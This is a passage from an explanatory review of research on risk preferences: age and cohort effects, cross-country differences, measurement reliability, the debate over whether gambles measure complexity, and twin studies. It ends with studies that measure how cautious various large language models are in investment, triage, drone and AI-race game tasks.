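| 30 | −0.07 | 52% |
| 40 | −0.16 | 55% |
| 50 | −0.28 | 58% |
| 60 | −0.42 | 62% |
| 70 | −0.58 | 67% |

The 0.58 drop is larger than the 0.45 gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Even so, a random 70-year-old outscores a random 20-year-old from the same country one time in three.

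Willingness to take risks falls with age in both the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the other countries surveyed. The fitted curve gets steeper with age, but its formula lets it bend in only one direction, so it could not show a decline that speeds up in middle age and levels off later.

### Ageing or year of birth?

Gallup carried out the interviews in 2012, when a 70-year-old was born around 1942 and a 20-year-old around 1992. The older person may have become more cautious with age, or may have been cautious since childhood in the 1940s. In a single survey, everyone of the same age was born in the same year, so no analysis of that survey alone can separate the two explanations.

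Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, only partly solve this problem. As participants get ten years older, events during those years may also make everyone more cautious. Age always equals the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these numbers determine the third.

*Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with two large panels. Every year from 1993 to 2011, people in the Dutch panel said how far they agreed with six statements about investing, such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe." People in the German panel rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in six of the years between 2004 and 2011. The next table shows the estimated change in willingness to take risks per year of age, in standard deviations.

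| What the model includes besides age | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.010 | −0.012 |
| Survey year | −0.009 | −0.012 |
| Birth year | −0.024 | −0.022 |
| Birth year and economic growth | −0.021 | −0.022 |

The models with survey year and with birth year fit the data equally well, because they are the same equation rearranged. If b is the effect of a year of age and c the effect of a calendar year, then

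b × age + c × survey year = (b + c) × age + c × birth year

In the German data, b is −0.012 and c is −0.010, so the model implies that a German followed through these years became about 0.022 standard deviations less willing to take risks each year. This could be because ageing makes people slightly more cautious and the whole population was also becoming more cautious. Or ageing could have nearly twice that effect, and people born later could be more cautious than earlier generations were at the same age.

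To isolate the effect of age, Dohmen and colleagues assumed that calendar years affect risk preference only through the state of the economy. Economic growth does not follow a straight line over time, so its effect can be separated from that of aging. On this assumption, willingness to take risks falls by about 0.02 standard deviations a year until roughly age 65 and more slowly after that. The result barely changed when they adjusted for education and income, and the decline remained when they replaced growth with unemployment or stock market returns.

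But any slow trend unrelated to the economy would still look like ageing. For example, people might rate themselves differently once they have answered the same question several times. Two other statistical methods that don't rely on economic growth gave a smaller decline in Germany, though still clearly above zero. When Dohmen and colleagues used only changes within each person, the decline was similar in Germany but smaller in the Netherlands.

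Between the ages of 20 and 65, a decline of 0.022 a year adds up to about one standard deviation, and a decline of 0.012 a year adds up to about half of one. An AI system that serves 20-year-olds and 65-year-olds today needs the smaller number, because it measures how the two groups differ now, whatever the reason. The larger number is a better guide to how much one user may change over a working life, if the trend continues.

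Older people describe themselves as more cautious, and they also choose more cautiously when money is at stake. In a 2005 German experiment with 452 people and real payments, willingness to take risks fell by 0.009 standard deviations per year of age among men and 0.013 among women. Their self-ratings fell by 0.010 and 0.016. Participants were told all the odds, so older people's caution probably doesn't come from overestimating the danger.

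Josef, Richter and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span*, used the same German panel as Dohmen and colleagues, with data up to 2014 from 44,076 people aged 18 to 85. They also found an average decline, but people changed at different rates, and the pattern varied between areas of life. An earlier study they cite compared people of different ages at one time and found the steepest declines for financial and recreational risks and shallower ones for social, ethical and health risks. Because Josef and Dohmen's teams used the same panel, their results do not independently confirm each other.

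Gregory Samanez-Larkin, one of Josef's co-authors, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release that people too often assume risk-taking "changes dramatically with age". The data support his caution, with age alone accounting for only 3 per cent of the variation between people in the Netherlands and 4 per cent in Germany.

### Do economic experiences leave a lasting mark?

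Generations may differ because they lived through different events. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied whether people who have lived through poor stock returns take less financial risk afterwards. Dohmen and colleagues report that people who had experienced the Great Depression were less willing to take financial risks than people who had not, and that recent experiences also mattered.

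Crashes and booms come at irregular intervals, so people's experience of them doesn't rise or fall steadily with their year of birth. This makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of ageing. It is harder to say which experience mattered, since people who lived through the Depression saw mass unemployment as well as falling share prices. They may also have come to expect lower returns from shares, which would be a change in their beliefs and not necessarily in their risk preference.

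In the Dutch and German panels, people were more willing to take risks when the economy was growing faster. Each extra percentage point of growth was associated with an increase of 0.026 standard deviations in the Netherlands and 0.039 in Germany. These estimates imply that a swing from 2 per cent growth to a 4 per cent contraction would lower willingness to take risks by 0.16 standard deviations in the Netherlands and 0.23 in Germany. The German drop would equal about ten years of ageing, although it should reverse when growth returns. The German estimate rests on only six survey years, including the recession year 2009. Something else about 2009 could have made Germans cautious, and interviewing more people in those years would not rule that out.

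The Depression result suggests that one early generation was unusually cautious about money, but these findings don't mean that each generation is bolder than the one before. In the Dutch and German models that include birth year, people born later were more cautious at any given age.

### Why the decline is weaker in some countries

*Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) examined how 147,118 people in 77 countries answered the World Values Survey question about adventure and taking risks. Willingness to take risks fell with age in the vast majority of countries, but much less in some than in others.

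Marriage and parenthood may cause part of the decline. Parents scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than people without children, and married people scored 0.09 lower than unmarried people. When Mata, Josef and Hertwig adjusted for parenthood, marriage, employment and education, the average decline shrank by 28 per cent. People with dependants have more to lose from a bad outcome, but cautious people may also be more likely to marry and have children.

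To explain the differences between countries, the researchers built an index of hardship by averaging six statistics: the homicide rate, income per head, income inequality, infant mortality, life expectancy and the ratio of boys to girls in primary education. They put all six on a common scale so that higher values mean harder conditions. The index had a correlation of 0.56 with a country's age slope, with willingness to take risks falling less with age where life was harder. In their model, the decline in a country one point above average on the index is about a third smaller than average.

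The table compares the decline the model predicts from hardship alone with the decline estimated for each country. The average country has a value of 100.

| Country | Hardship index | Predicted decline | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −1.01 | 134 | 159 |
| United States | −0.26 | 109 | 155 |
| China | −0.03 | 101 | 125 |
| South Africa | 1.74 | 41 | 67 |
| Japan | −1.07 | 136 | 38 |
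| India | 0.34 | 89 | 21 |
| Nigeria | 1.53 | 48 | 8 |

In Nigeria, older people were almost as willing to take risks as younger people. Willingness to take risks tended to fall less with age in countries with more hardship. Japan is the clearest exception, with little hardship and a shallow decline. Its overall willingness to take risks was about half a standard deviation below the average country's, so Japanese scores had less room to fall.

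Mata, Josef and Hertwig interpret the pattern with life-history theory, which concerns how living things divide their time and energy between survival and reproduction. Where many people die young and competition for resources is fierce, people may leave more descendants by taking risks to have children early than by planning for a long life. Where life is secure, they do better by avoiding danger and investing in a few children. The theory doesn't clearly predict that risk-taking declines steadily with age. The researchers acknowledge that very old people have little future left to protect, so they might be expected to take more risks. One proposed answer is that old people gain more by passing resources to their children.

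Careless answers are another possible explanation, as they were for the smaller gender gap in poorer countries. In this survey too, the gender gap was smaller where hardship was greater, at about 0.04 standard deviations in Nigeria and 0.28 in Germany. Both life-history theory and noisy data could explain that. Coincidence is less likely. Even if the 77 countries provide only as much information as 27 independent ones, as in the earlier rough calculation for inequality, a correlation of 0.56 is well above the 0.38 needed for significance.

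The survey also compares people of different ages at about the same time, so these slopes mix the effects of ageing with those of birth year. In a country that has recently become much richer, the old and the young grew up under very different conditions, and a single hardship score for the country does not capture that difference.

### Stated odds and odds learned by experience

Experiments give less consistent results than surveys on whether older people avoid risk. In 2011, Mata and colleagues combined 29 studies of younger and older adults. Which group took more risk depended on the task, according to the summary in *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

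| Task | What participants do | Who took more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task | Draw cards from several decks and find out which ones pay | Older adults |
| Behavioral investment allocation strategy | Choose repeatedly between stocks and a bond while learning which stock is better | Older adults |
| Balloon Analogue Risk Task | Pump up a balloon for money, and lose the money if it bursts | Younger adults |

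Participants in these tasks aren't told the odds at the start, so they have to learn them. In the Iowa task, the decks with the largest wins lose money over time, so a person who is slow to notice this will keep drawing from them and look like a risk-taker. In the balloon task, most people stop pumping too early to earn the most money, and someone who is slow to learn that they could safely continue will look cautious. Slower learning could make the same person appear risk-seeking in one task and risk-averse in the other.

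Josef and colleagues note that meta-analyses find larger age differences in tasks that require learning than in gambles with stated odds. Some of what looks like a change in risk preference may therefore be a change in learning. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* also finds that paid tasks give less consistent scores for the same person than self-ratings do. This makes small age differences harder to detect with paid tasks.

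Even without a decline in learning, the age difference may depend on whether people can lose. In the gambling experiment in *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan*, each age group took fewer risks than the next younger one when a gamble could only end in a gain or nothing, though the correlation with age was weak (−0.10). Age made no difference when participants could only lose. When a gamble could end in either a gain or a loss, older people took very slightly more risk (a correlation of 0.02).

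The choices in the Global Preference Survey and the German experiment with real payments also involved only gains, so their results may overstate how much more cautious older people are about decisions that could leave them worse off, such as changing jobs or buying shares.

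## How much of the difference between individuals is a lasting trait?

Country, sex, age and self-rated mathematical ability together account for only 17 per cent of the variation in willingness to take risks in the Global Preference Survey. L'Haridon and Vieider also found that observable characteristics explain little of the variation between individuals, as did von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström in an earlier study of the Dutch population. Two German women of 40 who rate their mathematical ability equally can have very different scores. The difference may be lasting, or it may come from measurement error or a passing mood. Measuring the same people repeatedly can show whether it lasts.

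### How consistent are one person's answers?

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* has the largest collection of repeated measurements, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. The table gives its average results for three types of measure. Reliability is the share of variation between people that is not random error.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
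|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Report of risky behavior | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Task | Choosing between gambles, or pumping up a balloon for money | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Self-ratings are slightly less stable than answers to personality questions. They are most stable in middle age, and the correlation between two self-ratings falls as the years between them increase. The reliability of reported behavior ranges from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Tasks have low reliability in every domain, from 0.21 for insurance choices to 0.33 for investments.

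All these figures describe how people rank in willingness to take risks. They are compatible with the decline in that willingness with age, because everyone can become more cautious while the boldest people remain the boldest.

The reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings is close to the test–retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 that Falk and colleagues cite for questions like theirs. We can use these numbers to divide the variation in the Global Preference Survey into three parts, if we assume that country, sex, age and mathematical ability predict only the consistent part of a score.

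| Reliability of the score | Country, sex, age and mathematical ability | Other consistent differences between people | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 16% | 67% |

At a reliability of 0.5 to 0.6, demographics therefore account for 28 to 34 per cent of the consistent variation, compared with 17 per cent of the total. Most of the consistent variation is still among people who share all four characteristics. If it follows a bell-shaped distribution, two such people differ by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations on average after removing noise, which is more than the 0.45 between the averages of sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe.

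### How noise distorts a single measurement

Measurement noise makes people look more different from one another than they are. Suppose people's true certainty equivalents for an even chance of winning €20 average €9, with a standard deviation of €1.50. If a researcher measures them once, using a task with a reliability of 0.25, noise makes up three quarters of the variance in the measured values, and their standard deviation is €3, twice the true one.

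A participant with a measured certainty equivalent of €12 is €3 above average, but only a quarter of such a difference is likely to be real, so the best estimate of the true value is €9.75. The participant appears to enjoy risk but is probably slightly risk-averse. Any system that adapts to a user based on one such answer would make the mistake of treating the whole difference as real.

Noise also weakens the correlation between two measures, even if they capture the same trait:

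measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For a self-rating and a task with the average reliabilities above, the square root of the product of the reliabilities is √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. A perfect true correlation would therefore appear as 0.39, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.23. We should expect low correlations between measures, but noise alone can lower them only by a limited amount.

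### Do different measures agree?

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures of risk preference to test 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each participant spent a day answering questionnaires about their attitudes, reporting how much they smoked, drank and gambled, and completing eight tasks, seven of which paid money. The table shows the average correlations between measures, adjusted for age, sex and study centre.

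| | Self-ratings | Reported behavior | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Reported behavior | | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Tasks | | | 0.08 |

Participants' ranks on one task were hardly related to their ranks on the others. When the researchers averaged each participant's ranks across all the tasks, the averages were almost what random ranking would produce.

Even whether these participants counted as risk-seeking depended on the task. In six of the tasks, the share who did ranged from none in the balloon task to 79 per cent in a card game. Estimates of loss aversion also conflicted, with the typical participant weighing losses more heavily than gains in choices from a list but less heavily in the card game.

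Noise can't explain why self-ratings and tasks correlate so weakly. Frey and colleagues had 109 participants repeat all the measures after six months. The average test–retest correlation was 0.68 for self-ratings, 0.65 for reported behavior and 0.46 for tasks. With the figures for self-ratings and tasks, the formula raises the measured correlation of 0.06 to an estimated true correlation of about 0.11. Frey and colleagues also corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap between self-ratings and tasks remained. In the larger meta-analysis, differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed.

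So the tasks must differ in what they measure. The balloon task rewards learning, and other tasks reward arithmetic. Frey and colleagues also suggest that people may form a preference on the spot, depending on how a task presents its options. The payments may also have been too small for participants to care about, but this can't be the whole explanation, because participants were paid nothing for their self-ratings and those were more consistent.

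### A general tendency to take risks

People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, so researchers can extract a general factor from many tests. Frey and colleagues found a similar factor in their 39 measures and called it R. It summarizes what the self-ratings and reports of behavior have in common, and is almost unrelated to the tasks.

R had a test–retest correlation of 0.85 over six months, higher than that of almost any single measure. This is strong evidence of stable differences between people, although six months is a short time and the retest group was small.

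Part of this stability comes from combining many answers. If k measures have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their average is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula gives 0.85 for the 22 self-ratings, which have an average correlation of 0.20, and 0.44 for the nine task scores, which have an average correlation of 0.08. The match with 0.85 is only approximate because R is not a simple average, but the formula shows how questions that agree weakly can together produce a dependable score.

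A dependable general score can still be a weak predictor of a particular choice. R and seven narrower factors together explained 31 per cent of the variation in the measures, and R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or 19 per cent of the total. Its correlation with a typical measure is therefore about √0.19, or 0.44. Similar models in intelligence research explain about half of the variation. Frey and colleagues' model explained 53 per cent when they kept only the 13 best-fitting measures, none of which was a task.

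### Health, money and other areas of life

The narrower factors describe how people depart from their general tendency. Six cover health, money, recreation, impulsivity, traffic and work, and the seventh covers choices between gambles. A woman with an average R may climb mountains at weekends but keep her savings in the bank.

These departures seem less lasting than the general tendency. Their test–retest correlations were substantially lower than R's, and Frey and colleagues suggest they may partly reflect temporary states. They may also reflect circumstances. For example, someone who has just had a child may start driving more carefully without changing how they invest.

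*A systematic review and meta-analyses* found that how well two measures agreed depended more on whether they concerned the same area of life than on whether they were of the same type. The average correlation over all pairs of measures was 0.17, but averages for pairs of areas and types ranged from about −0.2 to 0.8. A measure of financial risk-taking is therefore a better guide to financial decisions than a measure of risky driving, although the general tendency links the two.

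### Which measures predict what people do?

In the Basel and Berlin data, self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.13 with reported behavior, and paid tasks had one of 0.03. Economists have often preferred paid tasks because people have no money at stake when they rate themselves. If that were the main problem with self-ratings, the tasks should have predicted behavior better.

This comparison somewhat favors self-ratings, because the participants also reported the behavior themselves. A person who likes to appear daring may exaggerate both. Frey and colleagues therefore point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which friends or relatives described the participants. These descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with the participants' self-reports and about 0.1 with tasks, so self-reports can't be just boasting.

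The Global Preference Survey provides similar evidence from many more countries. In almost every country, people who scored higher on willingness to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. Together with the earlier German study, in which the general self-rating predicted risky behavior, this is good evidence that the score measures something real. It is weaker evidence about how the trait affects people's lives, because becoming self-employed may also lead people to describe themselves as risk-takers.

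Behavior is an imperfect guide to risk preference. Only people with access to a car can drive dangerously, and a heavy smoker may be addicted rather than indifferent to the danger. Mata, Frey and colleagues noted in 2018 that psychology and economics lacked studies of how well risk preference predicts later outcomes. The 2025 meta-analysis still found few such studies, and recommended testing measures of risk preference against objective records such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests.

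### Do gambles measure preferences or difficulty with the calculation?

A task can give consistent results and still measure something other than risk preference. Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that much of what economists have called risk preference is a response to the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

His experiment used sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid the participant its contents, which gave a 90 per cent chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the computer opened all the boxes and paid the total divided by 100, which was $22.50 for certain. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, using choice lists like those in the experiments described earlier.

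A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at anything other than its payment is mistaken. Yet participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, just as people overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. They also behaved as if they were loss-averse in mirrors where they could not lose. The participants who made the largest mistakes with mirrors also departed furthest from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concluded that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as part of what people want.

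Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data. In the abstract posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025), they attribute his results to measurement error caused by a confusing design. Simonsohn set out the evidence on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. The median participant among the rest valued mirrors correctly, but still overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones in lotteries.

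The confusion matters because random answers can look like probability weighting, as may have happened with the Nigerian students in l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment. Careless participants would show this pattern for both lotteries and mirrors, which would make the two correlate. There are signs of such carelessness in Oprea's experiment, where about 21 per cent of participants valued a smaller chance of the same prize more highly than a larger one, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly, 12 per cent still did this.

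Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He also showed that the result depends on using the median. Among participants without a single error, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the usual direction, and mistakes in valuing mirrors still predicted departures from expected value in valuing lotteries.

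Both sides can be right about these numbers, because most of the participants who understood the rules valued mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors that shifted the average. The two sides disagree about how to interpret those errors. Oprea points out that about three quarters of the errors went in the direction that prospect theory predicts. But random answers would err in that direction at least as often. On a choice list that runs evenly from $0 to $25, a random answer overvalues a 10 per cent chance nine times in ten and a 25 per cent chance three times in four. The direction of the errors therefore doesn't show whether they came from a systematic mistake or from carelessness.

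A simpler design avoids the problem by having people choose directly between $2.50 and a 10 per cent chance of $25. Random answers then pull the result towards an even split instead of towards overvaluing the gamble. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by Wu, in which participants took more risk when the chance of winning was small than when it was large. With mirrors, the size of the fraction made no difference. The lottery results did not fully match prospect theory, since only about half of the participants took the 10 per cent gamble.

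### Can researchers tell a mistake from a preference?

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) broadens the dispute to the question of when a choice is improvable, meaning that someone with the same information and goals, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently. The paper tests three ways of detecting such choices in experiments with more than 4,000 participants.

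Oprea's method compares risky tasks with similar riskless ones. Researchers applied it to people's reluctance to take small gambles and to the pattern in Stefánsson's version of the Allais choices, where people prefer a smaller, certain prize to a larger, uncertain one but switch to the larger prize when both chances shrink in proportion. Both patterns also seemed to appear in the riskless tasks, but some participants mistakenly thought those tasks involved risk. Among participants who understood the tasks, both patterns remained strong in the risky ones and largely disappeared in the riskless ones.

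Another method uses people's confidence in their own decisions. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have found that people who are less sure of their decisions tend to respond less when the details of a problem change. They call this lack of confidence cognitive uncertainty, and it could account for part of probability weighting. Someone who isn't sure how much a 10 or 90 per cent chance is worth may give both a value near the middle.

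Bernheim and colleagues don't dispute that such links exist, but they warn against treating low confidence as a sign of a mistake. Participants often said they lacked confidence because they didn't know whether the gamble would pay off, or because they liked both options about equally. In the risky tasks, less confident participants also responded more strongly to changes in the problem, the opposite of what Enke and Graeber's explanation would suggest. The two methods also gave contradictory results, since comparison with riskless tasks classed caution about small gambles as a mistake, while low confidence pointed to the absence of caution.

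The third method, checking whether people understand the facts of the decision, did not identify either pattern as the result of mistakes. But it missed a substantial share of the mistakes in riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answer, so it may miss mistakes in risky tasks too.

So nobody has shown that ordinary caution is mostly a failure of arithmetic. The detailed shape of a probability weighting curve is less certain, because random answers produce a similar shape. For gambles with even odds, random answers average out at the expected value, so the certainty equivalents for even chances, which the Global Preference Survey and much of the Ethiopian evidence rely on, are less vulnerable to this problem than estimates of α. The survey's self-rating involves no calculation.

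### Are people who are better at mathematics more willing to take risks?

If gambles partly measure difficulty with calculation, people who calculate well should choose differently. In the Global Preference Survey, each extra point of self-rated mathematical ability, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.046 standard deviations more willingness to take risks. Someone who rated themselves at 8 would score 0.23 standard deviations higher than someone of the same country, sex and age who rated themselves at 3. That gap is slightly larger than the one between women and men. The association was positive in almost every country.

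Experiments with better measures of ability give different results. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a 2022 meta-analysis, compared two explanations for links between ability and risk-taking. People with lower ability may evaluate risks differently, or they may simply make more errors. The paper concluded that ability affects errors but not risk preferences. According to the paper, the two are easy to confuse because random choices look like risk-seeking in most tasks.

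Other studies also found little link between ability and a general taste for risk. L'Haridon and Vieider found that ability mainly affected how students responded to probabilities and had less effect on their overall tolerance of risk. In Frey and colleagues' study, cognitive ability was not systematically related to R, although participants who were good with numbers were slightly more willing to choose risky lotteries.

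Errors don't seem to explain the link in the Global Preference Survey either. A person who answers its five staircase questions at random scores 16.5 on average, slightly higher than a risk-neutral person. If careful respondents are mostly risk-averse, errors should make people look bolder than they are, but people with low self-rated ability looked more cautious.

Part of the link may also come from some respondents giving themselves high ratings on everything. The survey asked about mathematical ability and willingness to take risks on the same 11-point scale. Self-rated mathematical ability was also positively related to all five of the other traits, including ones as different as trust in strangers and readiness to take revenge, as we would expect if people's use of rating scales contributed to the link. Separate results for the staircase and the self-rating of risk-taking would show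 how much it contributed.

A habit of choosing high numbers can last for years, so it would raise test–retest correlations and look like a stable risk preference. Some of the 33 to 43 per cent of the survey's variance attributed earlier to other consistent differences between people may therefore be a lasting difference in how they answer surveys.

### Genes and measurement

A lasting trait can come from genes, upbringing or later experience. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. They measure how strongly the trait correlates within each kind of twin pair. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, twice the difference between the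 two correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability. Genome-wide studies instead look for genetic variants that are more common among people who take more risks.

Both methods give lower estimates when the measure of risk preference is less reliable, because random error is not inherited. Suppose that genes account for half of the lasting differences between people. A twin study using a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 should then find a heritability of about 30 per cent, and one using a task with a reliability of 0.25 should find only about 12 per cent. A low estimate from one gambling task is therefore weak evidence that genes matter little. Frey and colleagues note that genetic studies have often relied on a single self-rating or task, and recommend combining several measures.

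Heritability within a country also doesn't explain why countries differ. Genes could account for much of the variation among Germans and among Ghanaians, even if differences in income, family support or history produced the entire gap between the two countries' averages.

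## What risk preferences do current AI models show?

Researchers have tested how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose between investments. Most of the models tested are risk-averse, but some are several times more cautious than others. Both training and instructions can change how much risk a model takes.

A model's risk preference is a regularity in its choices. If a model keeps taking a sure 80 dollars over an even chance of 50 or 150, we can describe it with a γ of about 2, as we would a person, without claiming that it fears or wants anything. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stable differences in caution between models from the way a model adjusts its choices when the risks change.

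Models are easier to measure than people in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each in a new conversation, so that no answer influences the next.

### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between portfolios. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and option B has an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The models had to answer with a single letter. The prompt didn't mention any attitude to risk, so the choices show each model's default.

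Buchanan and Foster assumed that each model ranks portfolios by

μ − b × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A model with b = 0 is risk-neutral, and a higher b means more risk aversion. All 12 models had a b clearly above zero, and the highest was nearly four times the lowest.

The table converts four of these estimates into more familiar terms. The γ values apply to someone with all their wealth in the portfolio and a return of 5 per cent. The last column shows the expected return at which the model would accept a standard deviation of 30 per cent instead of option A's 10 per cent.

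| Model | b | Implied γ | Expected return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.7 | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 1.1 | about 9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.6 | about 11% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 2.7 | about 17% |

So two users who ask different models about the same investment could get opposite recommendations. None of these values is unusual for a person. Elminejad and colleagues estimate a mean γ of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

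The models consistently preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But irrelevant details also affected their choices. When both options were identical, most models strongly favored one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect from their estimates by presenting each pair in both orders. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two over the other.

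These details matter most when a model is nearly indifferent between the options, because a small effect can then reverse its choice. Requiring a single-letter answer is another limitation, since a model might choose differently if it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Separating judged risk from action

A model that turns down a risky option may be risk-averse or may have overestimated the danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations, much as Weber and Hsee did with investors. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2.

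| Task | What the participant judges (0–100) | What counts as taking more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone through wind and obstacles | Danger of the environment | Pressing forward instead of making corrective moves |
| Sorting emergency patients | Danger to the patient | Assigning a less urgent category |
| Investing in three assets | Risk in the market | Putting more into the most volatile asset |

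Sun and colleagues sorted the actions in each task into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most risk-taking). They then estimated E(x), the average category a participant chooses when their judged risk is x, with x rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The participant's score is the average height of that curve:

score = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Suppose two models both rate a patient's danger at 60 out of 100, but one assigns the patient to the second most urgent category and the other to the third. The model that chose the third category is taking more risk for the same judged danger, and it gets a higher score if it also does this at other levels of danger.

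Each model completed 100 trials per task. The next table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to most risk-taking (6).

| Rank | Drone | Patients and investments (same order in both) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

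Without Grok 4, the other five models are in the same order in all three tasks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so three random orders would all match only once in 14,400 times. Any of the six models could have been left out, which raises the chance to at most about one in 2,400.

Grok 4 took the most risk with the drone and the least in the other two tasks. It was also the least consistent model when Sun and colleagues repeated identical situations. Among patients it gave similar danger ratings, it chose its most common category 66 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time.

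The stable order may not reflect risk preference alone, because the method relies on each model's own danger ratings. If one model gave each patient the same urgency category as another model does, but rated the danger 20 points higher, it would look bolder. A patient it rated at 60 would be rated at 40 by the other model, and so would get a less urgent category than patients the other model rated at 60. A tendency to give high or low ratings could carry over from drones to patients to investments and keep the order stable.

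The tasks also differ from the choices economists use to measure risk preference. In the published settings for the investment task, all three assets have the same expected return, so a participant could gain little on average by choosing the volatile one. In the drone task, moves up or down count as cautious, although the wind pushes the drone sideways and some of these moves may just be steps around walls.

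### Are models less varied than people?

Sun and colleagues also concluded that the models fall in a narrow band near the middle of the human range. They based this on a chart of the scores and did not test whether the models' narrower spread could be due to chance.

Even if models' risk preferences varied as much as people's, six models would typically cover only about half the range of 100 people. In a bell-shaped distribution, the highest and lowest of six random draws are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with about 5 for 100 draws.

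Measurement noise makes the comparison more uneven. Averaging over 100 trials removes most of the noise from a model's score, but the people had at most 15 minutes per task. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.25, the average for risk tasks in the meta-analysis described earlier, their measured standard deviation would be twice the true one. Six models that varied as much as people really do would then cover only about a quarter of the measured human range. So we should expect a narrow band in the chart even if models and people vary equally.

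Sun and colleagues suggest that training averages over many people's feedback and so gives models a middling attitude to risk. This is a conjecture, because they did not compare models before and after that training.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, asked 50 models the Global Preference Survey's question about willingness to take risks, 100 times each. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average answers ranged from 0 to 8.1. Many were small, freely available models, which may vary more than the few models most people use.

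In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models and people played a game about competing to develop AI, in which each player could act safely or unsafely. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe action 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, but two Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 per cent of the time. Before the game, the human participants chose from a range of cautious to bold gambles in the Eckel–Grossman task. When they were grouped by the gamble they chose, every group averaged between 49 and 62 per cent unsafe actions.

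Those models clearly vary widely. But the human figures are group averages, which hide the differences between individual players. The gambles people chose also hardly predicted how they played the game, so it seems to measure mainly something other than risk preference, such as strategy or attitudes to safety.

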